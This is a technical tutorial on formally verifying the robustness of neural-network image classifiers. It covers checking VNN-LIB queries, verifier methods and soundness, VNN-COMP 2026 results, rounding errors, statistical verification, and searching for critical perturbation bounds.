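The official parser and type checker will find spelling mistakes, undeclared names such as RV, and pixel numbers outside the declared shape. Checking the syntax is worthwhile even for files by experts. The sample output in Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey's paper contains `(0 <= y1)`, with the operator in the middle, although the grammar in the same paper puts it first. Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB's Python package reads VNN-LIB 2.0, while version 0.0.1 reads VNN-LIB 1.0.

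A parser cannot tell whether the file describes the intended property. A few small changes to the query, each with a known answer, can reveal most mistakes. For the two-pixel query, they are:

| Change | Expected answer | Likely mistake if the answer differs |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the output line | sat | Contradictory input limits |
| Fix the inputs at the clean image, (0.6, 0.4) | unsat | Reversed output condition or wrong reference class |
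| Fix the inputs at a known counterexample, (0.5, 0.5) | sat | Missing alternative or reversed output condition |
| Widen the limits to 0.1 and restore the output line | sat | Limits that are too narrow or attached to the wrong pixels |

Deleting the output line matters most when the original answer was "unsat". If the writer swaps the lower and upper limits of a single pixel, no image can satisfy both, so the answer is "unsat" for every network. The file then appears to prove robustness even though it covers no images.

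Pal and colleagues' listing fails the clean-image test because it would return "sat" if the network labels the original image as they assume. The test works only if the network classifies the clean image correctly. If the attack excludes the original image, as darkening attacks often do, the writer also needs to check that the original violates at least one input constraint.

One known counterexample is not enough to check the output condition for a classifier with many classes, because it may test only one of the alternatives. The writer can test the condition on made-up scores without running the network. For ten classes, this takes nine lists of scores, each with a different wrong class slightly ahead of the reference class and the rest far behind, plus one list in which the reference class leads. The condition should be true for the first nine and false for the last.

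To check the pixel order, the writer can load the file with the verifier's own software, arrange the lower limits in the shape of the image and display them as a picture, where a transposed digit is easy to see. This check is particularly important with NNV, because the user sets which dimensions of an ONNX model are the height, width and colour channel.

Limits such as 8/255 have no exact decimal form, so they have to be rounded in the file. Rounding lower limits down and upper limits up keeps every intended image inside the query, so an "unsat" result still covers them all. It can also let in images slightly outside the original limits, so any counterexample needs checking against those limits.

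The last check is whether the solver has the right network file. A version 2.0 query gives the network's shape and number type but doesn't identify a particular ONNX file, so that engineers can export a model again without rewriting its queries. A solver will therefore accept the wrong network if its inputs and outputs match. Engineers can tell later which network the solver examined if they keep a checksum of the ONNX file with each verdict, along with the ONNX and VNN-LIB versions.

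## Running the query and reading the verdict

A verifier has to find a counterexample among infinitely many images or show that none exists. It can split the problem into cases simple enough to solve exactly, or enclose all the network's possible outputs in a larger, simpler set and check that set instead. Most leading tools combine both methods.

### Splitting and enclosing

An exact method treats positive and negative inputs to a ReLU unit as separate cases. Once it has fixed a case for every unit, the network is a linear function of the pixels, and a linear solver can find the lowest margin. The method needs to split a unit into these cases only if its input can be either positive or negative within the input set, but 30 such units allow about a billion combinations.

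An enclosing method avoids the combinations by giving each unit a range, or a set of straight lines, that its output cannot cross. Suppose an attack has one coefficient t, between −1 and 1, and the margin is

ReLU(2t) − ReLU(t) + 0.1.

The margin is 0.1 when t is negative and t + 0.1 when t is positive, so the network is robust. Whether a verifier can prove this depends on its method:

| Method | What it uses | Lower limit on the margin | Verdict |
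|---|---|---|---|
| Separate ranges | ReLU(2t) is at least 0, and ReLU(t) is at most 1 | −0.9 | Unknown |
| Straight lines | ReLU(2t) is at least 0 and at least 2t, and ReLU(t) is at most (t + 1)/2 | −0.4 | Unknown |
| Splitting at t = 0 | Both units return 0 on the left, and 2t and t on the right | 0.1 | Verified |

The lines give a better limit than the ranges because they keep some of the connection between the two units, which both depend on t. They are still too loose in the middle, where ReLU(t) is 0 but its line allows 0.5.

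Branch and bound combines the methods. The verifier first computes a limit with straight lines. If the limit is negative, it splits the problem in two and tries again on each half, where the lines fit more closely. It can split a ReLU unit into its two cases or cut the input set. Cutting the input set suits an attack with one shared coefficient, because it has only one interval to halve. With a coefficient for each of 784 pixels, halving every interval once would produce 2^784 boxes.

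α,β-CROWN, which won VNN-COMP in both 2025 and 2026, runs branch and bound on a graphics processor (GPU), which can handle many pieces at once. NNV usually tries a series of methods instead. According to its developers' description in the report by Ladner and colleagues, it first tests sample images for a counterexample, then tries a loose enclosure, then a tighter one, and finally an exact analysis where that is possible.

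### Soundness and completeness

A verifier is sound if every property it reports as verified holds. It is complete if, given enough time, it always reaches "verified" or "violated".

Enclosing methods are sound but usually incomplete. The enclosure contains every output the network can produce, so if the reference class wins throughout the enclosure, it wins for every image. If it loses at some point in the enclosure, that point may not be the output of any image.

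SobolBox, one of the entrants in 2026, samples the network's outputs and searches for the extremes, so the range it computes may be narrower than the true one. Its developer describes its "unsat" results as "high-confidence but unsound".

Even a complete verifier may not finish in a reasonable time. For one benchmark in the 2026 competition, Konstantin Kaulen first ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness properties with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. It timed out on 2,994 of them (5 per cent), and on 14 per cent of those for the hardest network.

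The two-pixel classifier shows how the choice of method affects the verdict. If each pixel of (0.6, 0.4) can change by up to ε, the score of class 0 can fall from 1.0 to 1.0 − 2ε, and the score of class 1 can rise from 0.9 to 0.9 + 2ε. Bounding the scores separately therefore gives a lower bound of 0.1 − 4ε on the margin, whereas the exact worst case, as before, is 0.1 − 2ε.

| Limit ε | Separate scores: 0.1 − 4ε | Verdict | Exact: 0.1 − 2ε | Verdict |
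|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.02 | Verified | 0.06 | Verified |
| 0.04 | −0.06 | Unknown | 0.02 | Verified |
| 0.06 | −0.14 | Unknown | −0.02 | Violated |

At 0.06, the exact method can return the counterexample (0.54, 0.46), where class 1 leads by 1.02 to 1.00. The faster method returns "unknown" both at 0.04, where the classifier is robust, and at 0.06, where it isn't. An attack could settle the 0.06 case by finding the counterexample, so many verifiers run an attack before they attempt a proof. At 0.04 no counterexample exists, so only a tighter method can prove robustness.

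### Counting the unknown results

The MathWorks manual page for *verifyNetworkRobustness*, a verification function in MATLAB, includes an example that tests a digit classifier on 500 images. The function returns 38 as verified, none as violated and 462 as "unproven", meaning unknown.

The results prove the network robust on 7.6 per cent of the images and leave the rest unproven. The true share could be anywhere from 7.6 per cent, if the network fails on every unproven image, to 100 per cent, if it is robust on all of them.

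The bound in this example is also easy to misread, because the text gives it as 0.01 per pixel but the code that produced the counts sets it to 0.1. A later example on the same page does use 0.01, with the same network, another random selection of 500 images and a method that adjusts its lines to get tighter limits.

| Limit in the code | Verified | Violated | Unproven | Share of images that are robust |
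|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 38 | 0 | 462 | 7.6% to 100% |
| 0.01 | 493 | 2 | 5 | 98.6% to 99.6% |

The verifier can prove nearly everything at 0.01, though someone relying on the text of the first example would conclude that it could prove very little. Both the limit and the method differ between the two runs, so the table doesn't show how much each contributed. The limit probably matters more, since the default method also verified all ten images in a smaller test at 0.01.

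Adding an attack can reduce the number of unproven results. In another example, MathWorks runs an attack from 100 starting points on a different digit classifier, again with a limit of 0.01. Of 20 images, 4 are verified, 13 are violated and 3 are unproven. The function can also return a separate verdict for each wrong class, which helps when just one of them causes an unproven result.

A report should therefore give the number of verified images, counterexamples and timeouts, along with the method and the time limit. Two networks with the same share of verified images can be very different if one has many counterexamples and the other has many timeouts.

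### Results from VNN-COMP 2026

Thirteen tools took part in VNN-COMP 2026, compared with seven in the final results for 2025. Tools gained 10 points for each correct answer, gained none for an unknown result, and lost 150 for a wrong answer or invalid counterexample. The regular track had 3,373 properties, many of them for networks that do not classify images, such as aircraft controllers.

| Tool | Properties decided | Share | Penalties |
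|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 94% | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 3,108 | 92% | 0 |
| PyRAT | 2,679 | 79% | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 78% | 94 |
| NNV | 1,991 | 59% | 0 |

Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built Vibecheck, a new tool, in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It came second overall with no penalties. SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entrant, ran an attack and then an enclosing method without splitting. It decided 46 per cent of the track's properties, so nearly half did not require branch and bound.

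The image benchmarks cover very different disturbances. The next table gives the results for α,β-CROWN, with the 2025 shares from Kaulen and colleagues.

| Benchmark | Disturbance | Verified, violated, undecided in 2026 | Decided in 2026 | Decided in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers, small colour photographs | ℓ∞, 1/255 | 123, 0, 77 | 61.5% | 62.5% |
| Networks trained to be verifiable | ℓ∞, 1/255, 2/255 or 8/255 | 27, 11, 22 | 63.3% | New in 2026 |
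| Traffic signs | ℓ∞, 1 to 15 grey levels | 0, 36, 9 | 80.0% | 95.6% |
| VGG-16, large photographs | From one pixel to all 150,528 values | 18, 0, 0 | 100% | 100% |
| MetaRoom, indoor objects | Camera shift of about 0.00001 m or turn of 0.00025° | 93, 6, 1 | 99.0% | 99.0% |

A high share in the last two columns means that the verifier reached an answer, which may be that the network is not robust. On the traffic-sign networks, whose weights are restricted to +1 and −1, α,β-CROWN decided 80 per cent of the cases, all by finding counterexamples.

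The shares also depend on how the organisers of each benchmark chose the images. For the vision transformers, they removed images that a simple method could verify and images for which an attack had found a counterexample. For the networks trained to be verifiable, Kaulen chose 18 of the 60 properties because α,β-CROWN had already timed out on them. The 63.3 per cent in the table is therefore much lower than the 95 per cent of the full test sets that the same verifier decided with a longer time limit.

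Comparisons between years are rough because many benchmarks use new images each year. On residual networks for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, α,β-CROWN's share rose from 64.5 to 80 per cent. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, it rose only from 87.5 to 88.5 per cent.

Network size alone is a poor guide to how hard verification is. VGG-16 has 138 million parameters, about 1,800 times as many as the larger of the two vision transformers, yet α,β-CROWN verified all 18 of its properties. Some of those properties let only a single pixel change, and the time limit averaged 20 minutes per property, compared with 100 seconds for the transformers.

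MetaRoom is the closest of these to an attack with one unknown coefficient, since a single number describes how far the camera moves. However, its query files give each pixel its own lower and upper limits, forming a box that contains all the possible views. The 93 verified results therefore hold for the real camera movements, but the six counterexamples may be images that no camera position could produce.

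### Rounding errors

Many verifiers ignore rounding, and its effects can differ between machines. In double-precision arithmetic, adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 from left to right gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding the last two first gives 0.6. Different processors add numbers in different orders, so if two classes have almost equal scores, the predicted class can depend on the machine.

In the 2025 competition, some inputs were counterexamples on one machine but not on another, as Wu (2025) explained in a message to the entrants, *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*. The organisers therefore published two sets of results. One required a counterexample to break the property with no error allowed when they reran it, and the other allowed an error of up to 0.000001.

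The change only swapped fifth and sixth place in the ranking, but it raised the number of penalties in the regular track from 62 to 495. SobolBox, with its unsound "unsat" results, accounted for 437 of them. Much of the increase came from contradictions that the exact rule had left unresolved. On CIFAR-100, for example, NNV received credit for verifying 190 of 200 properties, while α,β-CROWN received credit for 29 counterexamples. The total exceeds 200 by 19, so the two tools must have contradicted each other on at least 19 properties. With the tolerance, 19 of NNV's results became penalties, and it fell from first place on that benchmark to last. Rounding may not fully explain the contradictions, because NNV also has a statistical mode that does not prove a property for every image.

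A tolerance on the input limits can change the verdict. Suppose each pixel of (0.6, 0.4) can change by up to 0.0499999. The lowest margin is 0.0000002, so the property holds. A tolerance that allows an extra 0.000001 on each pixel lowers the margin to −0.0000018, and a counterexample appears. One tool could then prove the property and another could refute it, and both would be correct because they checked slightly different input sets.

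For 2026, the organisers required every counterexample to satisfy the original input limits exactly, and they ran each one in a fixed software environment. If the output violated the property exactly, the counterexample counted as proof that any tool reporting "verified" was wrong. If the output violated the property only when allowed a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still received full points, but no other tool lost any. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise, since the reference software also rounds its results and borderline cases could still be judged either way.

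Rounding can also undermine a "verified" result. MathWorks warns that rounding errors can occasionally build up until the network's actual output falls outside the computed bounds, including when the network runs as generated C or C++ code. PyRAT's developers claim protection against rounding errors on CPUs, but their 2026 description does not extend the claim to GPUs. An output condition that requires the reference class to lead by a small margin δ gives some protection on any machine.

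A counterexample is much easier to check than a proof. The user can confirm that the image is within the limits and run the network on it once, preferably on the hardware used in deployment. A "verified" result usually has no equivalent check, so the competition's organisers want solvers eventually to supply proofs that a separate program can check.

### Hidden counterexamples

The competition detects a false "verified" result mainly when another tool finds a counterexample. On the 2026 vision transformer benchmark, the tool ACT reported all 200 properties as verified, while no other tool verified more than 123. ACT received full marks because the images came from a set with almost all known counterexamples removed, and nobody found a new one. ACT may have been right, but it had ten penalties on other benchmarks, and the only evidence for the 77 or more additional results is its own output.

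Something similar had happened in 2023, when the verifier Marabou reported 100 per cent of the transformer benchmark as verified. The result later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver. *Testing Neural Network Verifiers* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2024), the first version of the SoundnessBench paper, uses this case to argue for tests with known answers.

Their networks are small and work on random data, either lists of ten numbers or images of 5 by 5 pixels. For each network, they chose ten inputs and planted a counterexample near a corner of the box around each one, changing every value by at least 98 per cent of the limit. They also included ten inputs without planted counterexamples, so that a developer could not assume "verified" was always wrong.

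Training the network to fail on the planted inputs conflicts with training it to resist attack elsewhere, because a network that is badly wrong at one point tends to be wrong nearby, where an attack can find it. Zhou and colleagues therefore stopped training for a larger error once the wrong class led by 0.01 at the planted input. They also trained against perturbations from the latest 300 rounds of attack, since training only on the newest ones made the network vulnerable to older ones again. They then ran a much stronger attack, with 1,000 starting points and 5,000 steps, and a standard collection of other attacks, and kept only the counterexamples that survived.

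Four verifiers then tried to prove properties that were known to be false:

- α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, when splitting on ReLU units, "verified" all ten false properties on two networks with average pooling, a layer that replaces each small patch of values with its mean. Splitting the input instead reduced the number of errors but did not eliminate them.
- The 2023 version of Marabou "verified" 19 of 20 false properties on vision transformers and all ten on a network that used the smooth function tanh instead of ReLU.
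- PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou made no such errors, but neither could run the transformers.

The errors in α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT probably had the same cause, because both tools compute their bounds with the auto_LiRPA library. Agreement between two verifiers is therefore weak evidence if they share the code that does the main calculation. It is more useful to check a result with a tool that has a separate implementation.

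Passing this test does not prove that a verifier is sound, because the networks are tiny and a bug may affect only a layer or size that they do not include. The test still catches mistakes that the usual comparison between tools would miss, and a version of it is now part of the competition. In 2026, it led to α,β-CROWN's only penalty and eight for NeuralSAT. The α,β-CROWN team had proposed the benchmark.

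### Statistical verification

For networks too large for these methods, conformal prediction offers a weaker guarantee from a random sample. A simple version for one image works as follows:

1. Choose a probability distribution for the coefficients, for example one in which every value between the limits is equally likely.
2. Draw m sets of coefficients from it, apply them to the image and compute the margin each time.
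3. Take the lowest of these margins as the threshold.

The guarantee has two percentages. The coverage, c, is the share of all possible draws whose margin is at or above the threshold. The confidence is the probability that the sample was good enough for the coverage claim to be true. The sample misleads only if all m draws come from the best c of the distribution, which has a probability of at most c^m, so the confidence is at least

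1 − c^m.

This simple version takes 5,807 draws to reach Hashemi and colleagues' usual 99.9 per cent coverage with 99.7 per cent confidence, because 0.999^5807 is just under 0.003. The number of draws does not depend on how many pixels or parameters there are, and each draw requires only one run of the network, so a statistical method can handle a network as large as their street-scene model. Their version computes a range for every output score of a segmentation network, but its two percentages mean the same thing.

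A positive threshold means that at least 99.9 per cent of draws keep the right class. It does not mean that the network has a 99.7 per cent chance of being robust. The remaining 0.1 per cent of draws may all be counterexamples, and more samples of the same kind can shrink that share but never reduce it to zero.

When each pixel can change independently by up to 0.051, the two-pixel classifier gets about one image in 5,200 wrong. There is a 33 per cent chance that 5,807 draws miss all of these images. If they do, the analyst would correctly report 99.9 per cent coverage, even though an attacker can fool the classifier every time. In the other 67 per cent of cases, the sample contains a counterexample and the verdict is "violated".

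The gap between random and deliberate disturbances grows with the number of coefficients. Suppose a margin depends equally on 784 pixels, each of which can change by up to ε. An attacker can move every pixel in the harmful direction, for a total change of 784ε. Random changes mostly cancel out, so their total has a standard deviation of about 16ε. The attacker's total is therefore about 48 standard deviations from the average, too far for random sampling to reach in practice.

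With one shared coefficient, the sample covers the possibilities much better. If the strength of a lamp is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 0.2, 99.9 per cent coverage leaves out strengths that together span at most 0.0002. But the guarantee still depends on the assumed distribution. If the network fails only above 0.1998 and the real lamp always runs at full strength, every photograph will be misclassified.

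## Finding the critical bound when none is given

Every query so far has used a given bound on the perturbation. When nobody knows how strong the perturbation will be, it is more useful to find how strong it can get before the classifier fails, which takes a series of queries.

The critical bound, ε*, is the largest bound at which the property still holds for one image and one network. For independent changes to (0.6, 0.4), the two-pixel classifier's lowest margin is 0.1 − 2ε. This reaches zero at ε = 0.05, where the classes tie, so the critical bound is 0.05. If a tie counts as a failure, the property holds for every bound below 0.05 but not at 0.05 itself, so there is no largest bound. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by defining ε* as the greatest number that no bound allowing a counterexample falls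 below, which is again 0.05.

A critical bound also depends on how the input set grows. If both pixels change by the same amount, the two-pixel classifier never fails on a legal image, so no critical bound exists within the legal pixel range. If each coefficient has its own limits, the writer must first choose a single number to search over, such as a factor s that multiplies all the limits. Suppose the first pixel can darken by up to 0.01·s and the second can brighten by up to 0.03·s. The lowest margin is then 0.1 − 0.04·s, which reaches zero at the critical factor, s = 2.5.

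### When a verdict carries over to other bounds

Write S(a) and S(b) for the input sets at two bounds, and suppose that S(a) lies inside S(b). Then:

- If the property holds on S(b), it holds on S(a), because every image in S(a) is also in S(b).
- If S(a) contains a counterexample, so does S(b), because the same image is in both.

Suppose the network and output condition stay fixed and the perturbation sets are nested, meaning that the set for a larger bound contains the set for any smaller one. The correct verdict then changes at most once as the bound grows, from "verified" to "violated". ℓ∞ balls around the same input are nested, with or without clipping. Sets formed by scaling coefficient intervals by a factor s are nested if every interval includes zero.

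Sets placed at different attack strengths are not nested. The small ReLU network used earlier to illustrate the darkening attack has a margin of

ReLU(ε − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − ε) − 0.1

at strength ε. Three sets of equal width give these results:

| Strengths in the set | Lowest margin | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 0.3 | Verified |
| 0.45 to 0.55 | −0.1 | Violated |
| 0.9 to 1 | 0.3 | Verified |

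The network fails only at strengths between 0.4 and 0.6. Someone running a binary search gets "violated" at the midpoint, then tests only weaker attacks and never learns that the strongest ones are harmless.

Keeping one end of the interval fixed solves the problem because the sets are then nested. For sets from 0 to u, this network's critical value of u is 0.4. Pal and colleagues' darkening sets run from 1 − Δε to 1, and the critical Δε is also 0.4. But the first result covers attacks at up to 40 per cent of full strength, while the second covers attacks at 60 per cent or more.

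### Binary search

With nested sets, binary search can find the critical bound:

1. Choose a lower end where the property holds and an upper end where it fails.
2. Query the midpoint.
3. If the verdict is "verified", make the midpoint the new lower end. If it is "violated", make it the new upper end.
4. Repeat until the ends are as close together as required.

Zero works as the lower end of the search range if the network classifies the clean image correctly. For an ℓ∞ ball, 0.5 usually works as the upper end. Every image is within 0.5 of a uniform mid-grey image, so at that bound an image can be robust only if its class is the one the network assigns to the grey image.

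Each query halves the interval, so searching a range R to a resolution r takes about log₂(R/r) queries. A range of 0.4 at a resolution of 0.002 contains 200 steps, which takes eight queries because 200 lies between 2⁷ (128) and 2⁸ (256). A resolution ten times finer takes only three more queries.

Bosman, Berger and colleagues, in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification* (2025), use a grid of this size, with the values 0.001, 0.003 and so on up to 0.399. On that grid, the search for the two-pixel classifier takes seven queries:

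| Query | Bound | Lowest margin | Verdict | ε* lies between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.199 | −0.298 | Violated | 0 and 0.199 |
| 2 | 0.099 | −0.098 | Violated | 0 and 0.099 |
| 3 | 0.049 | 0.002 | Verified | 0.049 and 0.099 |
| 4 | 0.073 | −0.046 | Violated | 0.049 and 0.073 |
| 5 | 0.061 | −0.022 | Violated | 0.049 and 0.061 |
| 6 | 0.055 | −0.010 | Violated | 0.049 and 0.055 |
| 7 | 0.051 | −0.002 | Violated | 0.049 and 0.051 |

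When a query returns a counterexample, Elsaleh and colleagues shorten the search by using its distance from the original image as the new upper end. If the first query had returned (0.53, 0.47), the upper end would have dropped to 0.07. With one shared coefficient, the value that produced the counterexample can be used as the new upper end.

### Timeouts leave an interval

When the verifier times out, neither end of the search interval changes. Suppose it proves the property at 0.003, times out at 0.005, 0.007 and 0.009, and finds a counterexample at 0.011. We then know only that the critical bound lies between 0.003 and 0.011. Bosman and colleagues call the width of this interval the verification gap, and they report the lower end because the verifier has proved the property there.

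Timeouts are most common near the critical bound ε*, where the search makes most of its queries. The lowest margin there is almost zero, so only a very precise calculation can determine its sign. Far below ε*, even a loose estimate of the margin is positive, and far above it, an attack usually finds a counterexample quickly.

The search needs a rule for what to try after a query times out. Elsaleh and colleagues keep both ends of the interval and move the next query closer to one end, alternating between the two. If the interval runs from 0.04 to 0.08 and the midpoint, 0.06, times out, they try 0.05, then 0.07, then 0.045, then 0.075. Queries near the ends are more likely to finish, and any answer narrows the interval.

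Bosman and colleagues instead run several queries at once. A "verified" result lets them stop any query at a smaller bound, and a "violated" result lets them stop any at a larger one. They tested this on 12 networks that classify MNIST digits, allowing one hour per query:

| Queries at once | Average queries per image | Average time per image |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.7 | 2 h 43 min |
| 2 | 11.8 | 1 h 52 min |
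| 8 | 28.5 | 1 h 14 min |
| 16 | 22.5 | 1 h 38 min |

The ordinary search averaged 12.7 queries instead of at most eight because some queries ran out of time or memory. Running sixteen queries at once was slower than running eight, which Bosman and colleagues attribute to each query having less memory. They also made 2,301 searches over training and test images, running two queries at once, and unanswered queries widened the final interval in about 2.6 per cent of these searches.

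These networks are small. On colour photographs and traffic signs, Bosman and colleagues found complete verification too expensive to give dependable critical bounds.

### Reusing work between queries

The queries in a search involve the same network and image, but most verifiers start each one from scratch. Two studies from 2026 tried to reuse results from one query in later ones.

Elsaleh and colleagues reuse what they call conflicts. A conflict is a combination of ReLU cases, such as "unit 3 positive and unit 8 negative", that the verifier has proved cannot contain a counterexample. The verifier records conflicts as it splits on ReLU units and can skip those combinations in later queries.

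A conflict remains valid if the input set shrinks, but may not hold if it grows. In the two-pixel classifier, both hidden units are positive on every image near (0.6, 0.4). At a bound of 0.04, a verifier can correctly record the conflict that no counterexample has both units positive. At 0.06, the image (0.54, 0.46) is a counterexample with both units positive, so a verifier that reused the conflict would skip it and wrongly return "verified". Because binary search moves both up and down, the verifier reuses conflicts in each query only from earlier queries at larger bounds.

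Elsaleh and colleagues built this into the verifier Marabou and searched for the critical bounds of 1,000 MNIST images to a precision of 0.001. The average time per image fell from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds, a speed-up of 1.35 times. Marabou solved 185 of the 1,000 images within the time limit, up from 160. Their best speed-up, 1.9 times, was on a different task, in which the verifier repeatedly splits one input set into smaller pieces.

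Bosman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification*, work at a lower level, inside the general-purpose optimisation solver that does the calculation. They encode the network as linear constraints, with whole-number variables representing the cases of the ReLU units. Changing ε alters only the constraints that limit the pixels, so the solver can warm-start a new query by reusing the search tree and the extra constraints it derived for an earlier one.

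They took ten MNIST images and three networks and ran queries at many bounds, concentrating on the region where the verdict changes. Of 798 queries solved from scratch, 474 reached the one-hour limit. They then repeated queries with a warm start from another bound for the same image and network:

| Earlier query | New query | Pairs | Average time from scratch | Average time with warm start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
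| Verified | Verified | 1,780 | 503 to 730 s | 16 to 83 s |
| Violated | Violated | 120 | 142 s | 731 s |
| Verified | Had timed out | 170 | 3,600 s | 341 to 877 s |
| Violated | Had timed out | 21 | 3,600 s | 512 s |

The ranges cover the averages for different networks. When both bounds were verified, warm-starting cut the average time by up to 97 per cent. Starting from a verified query also solved 170 queries that had previously timed out. Warm-starting made queries about five times slower when both bounds were violated, but this matters less in practice because most verifiers run an attack first, which would often find those counterexamples without a full search.

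The 97 per cent reduction is not comparable with the 1.35-fold speed-up, because Elsaleh and colleagues timed whole searches in an established verifier, while Bosman, Liu and colleagues timed single queries in SYMPHONY, an open-source solver. The second team chose SYMPHONY because it supports warm-starting and does not present it as state of the art. A faster verifier has less time to save, so it may gain less from the method, and nobody has yet tested the method inside α,β-CROWN.

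### Critical bounds across many images

A critical bound applies to one image. For each of the 12 networks, Bosman, Berger and colleagues computed critical bounds for the first 100 training images and the first 100 test images in MNIST, excluding any that the network misclassified. A network's critical bounds form a distribution, and the share of images with a critical bound above a given ε is the share that are robust at that ε. One set of searches therefore gives this share for every ε on the grid.

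It also shows how much a comparison between networks can depend on the bound. Two of the networks, called *net* and *relu_4_1024*, compare as follows on training images:

| Bound | *net* | *relu_4_1024* |
|---|---|---|
| 0.012 | 100% robust | 93% robust |
| 0.04 | 49% robust | 66% robust |

*net* ranks first at a bound of 0.012, a common choice, and second at 0.04, so a study that tested only one of these bounds would produce a ranking that is correct at that bound but wrong at the other.

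For 11 of the 12 networks, the critical bounds were consistent with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the values follow a bell curve. Under this distribution, most images have fairly small critical bounds and a few have much larger ones. If this pattern held generally, an engineer could estimate a network's robustness from a modest sample instead of running thousands of searches.

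The evidence that critical bounds follow a log-normal distribution is limited. Bosman, Berger and colleagues used a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the observed distribution and the proposed one. The test did not reject the log-normal distribution for 11 of 12 networks, but with about 100 images each, it could easily miss moderate departures. The pattern also did not hold for most of the networks they trained to resist attack. Even a good fit would not prove anything about a particular new image, which still needs its own query.

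The critical bounds of training and test images did not differ significantly for any of the 12 networks. This suggests that the networks were not noticeably more robust on images they were trained on, although the same caution about sample size applies.

An image that is hard to disturb on one network is not always hard to disturb on another. The rank correlation of critical bounds between pairs of networks averaged 0.55 on training images and 0.39 on test images, where 1 would mean that both networks rank the images in the same order. A critical bound therefore can't be transferred from one network to another, even if both were trained on the same data.

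### Networks that differ only in their seed

Le and Cao found with their ten digit classifiers that two training runs of the same design can give very different results. But they measured the share of images verified at fixed bounds, and a small difference in critical bounds can cause a large difference in that share. Around a bound of 0.007, the average share fell by about 30 percentage points for each 0.001 added to the bound. If one network's critical bounds were all 0.001 higher than another's, its verified share at 0.007 would be roughly 30 points higher, which is about the standard deviation they reported. So critical bounds may typically differ between seeds by only about 0.001, a quarter of one grey level. This estimate is rough because verification timed out on some of the unverified images, which may have been robust.

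Le and Cao repeated the experiment with photographs of the surface of Mars, which the networks sorted by whether they showed frost. The standard deviation was between 4.9 and 11.8 points, depending on the bound. They compared these figures with the improvements in verified robustness reported in 11 papers, which ranged from 2 to 9.85 points and were given without confidence intervals. The comparison is a good reason to train several networks before announcing an improvement of five points, but it does not show that any particular improvement was due to luck, because those papers used other networks, training methods and bounds.

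One response would be to train many networks and keep the most robust. The proofs for the chosen network would still be valid, but its advantage might not extend to new images. To test this, Le and Cao split their 100 images into two halves and compared how the ten networks did on each. For the digits, the correlation between halves was at least 0.966, so the networks that did better on one half also did better on the other. For the Mars photographs, it fell as low as 0.311. The Mars result is inconclusive because, with only ten networks, a correlation of 0.311 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.8.

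### When the image is unknown too

Critical bounds for test images do not guarantee robustness on new images. Global robustness extends the property to every possible image that the network classifies with enough confidence. The confidence restriction is needed because any classifier that uses more than one class has images so close to a class boundary that a tiny disturbance can change their classification.

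For the two-pixel classifier, changing each pixel independently by up to ε lowers the margin by at most 2ε, so every image with a margin above 2ε keeps its class. The image (0.6, 0.4) has a margin of 0.1, which equals 2ε at its critical bound of 0.05.

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, fix the allowed disturbances and search for the smallest margin above which none of them can change the class. Raising the required margin only removes images from consideration, so binary search would work here too.

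The verifier VHAGaR instead solves a single optimisation problem. Among the images that some allowed disturbance can push into another class, it finds the one with the highest margin. An attack that adjusts both the image and the disturbance gives the solver a starting solution to improve on. VHAGaR also gives the solver relations between the original and disturbed runs. For example, if a disturbance only brightens pixels, no pixel in the second run can be darker than in the first. The solver keeps a lower and an upper limit on the threshold, so stopping it early still gives a valid interval.

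Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen express the threshold as a percentage of the highest margin that any image can reach. With a three-hour time limit, VHAGaR's interval for the threshold was 1.9 percentage points wide on average, compared with 154.7 for Marabou with binary search. On the MNIST networks, all of Marabou's upper limits were above 100 per cent, so they ruled out no margin that an image can reach.

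For a digit classifier with 100 hidden units, trained to resist attack, VHAGaR found these thresholds, averaged over classes:

| Disturbance | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Same brightening of every pixel, up to 0.1 | 22% |
| Same brightening of every pixel, up to 0.25 | 37% to 38% |
| Independent changes, up to 0.05 | 57% to 58% |
| Independent changes, up to 0.1 | 80% to 81% |

The highest margin of any image in the dataset averaged 73 per cent. The guarantee in the last row therefore applies to few, if any, real digits. A guarantee for uniform brightening with the same limit of 0.1 applies to many more.

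These thresholds are probably too cautious for real digits, because they cover every possible image, including noise. When Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen checked 70,000 dataset images under independent changes of up to 0.1, the highest margin at which they found a failure was 42 per cent. A threshold for realistic digits alone might be much lower, but computing it would require a formal definition of a realistic digit, which does not exist.

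Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, instead measure confidence by the probability that the softmax layer gives to the winning class. They follow two inputs, x and y, through the network together. A zonotope is built like an ImageStar, except that each coefficient simply ranges from −1 to 1. If an input value can lie anywhere between 0 and 1 and the disturbance limit is 0.1, they write

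x = 0.5 + 0.45·a + 0.05·b and y = 0.5 + 0.45·a + 0.05·c.

Both inputs share the coefficient a, so they vary together across the whole range. The separate coefficients b and c let them differ by up to 0.1. The method also tracks the difference x − y through every layer, which gives much tighter limits than bounding the two runs separately and subtracting.

Athavale and colleagues verify two versions of the property. The asymmetric version requires a network that is confident about x to give every nearby y the same class. The symmetric version requires this only when the network is confident about both x and y. Suppose the confidence threshold is 80 per cent, and the network classifies an image as a dog with 95 per cent confidence but, after a small change, as a cat with 60 per cent confidence. This violates the asymmetric version but not the symmetric one. The symmetric version is weaker,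 but it makes sense if a person reviews every answer below the threshold.

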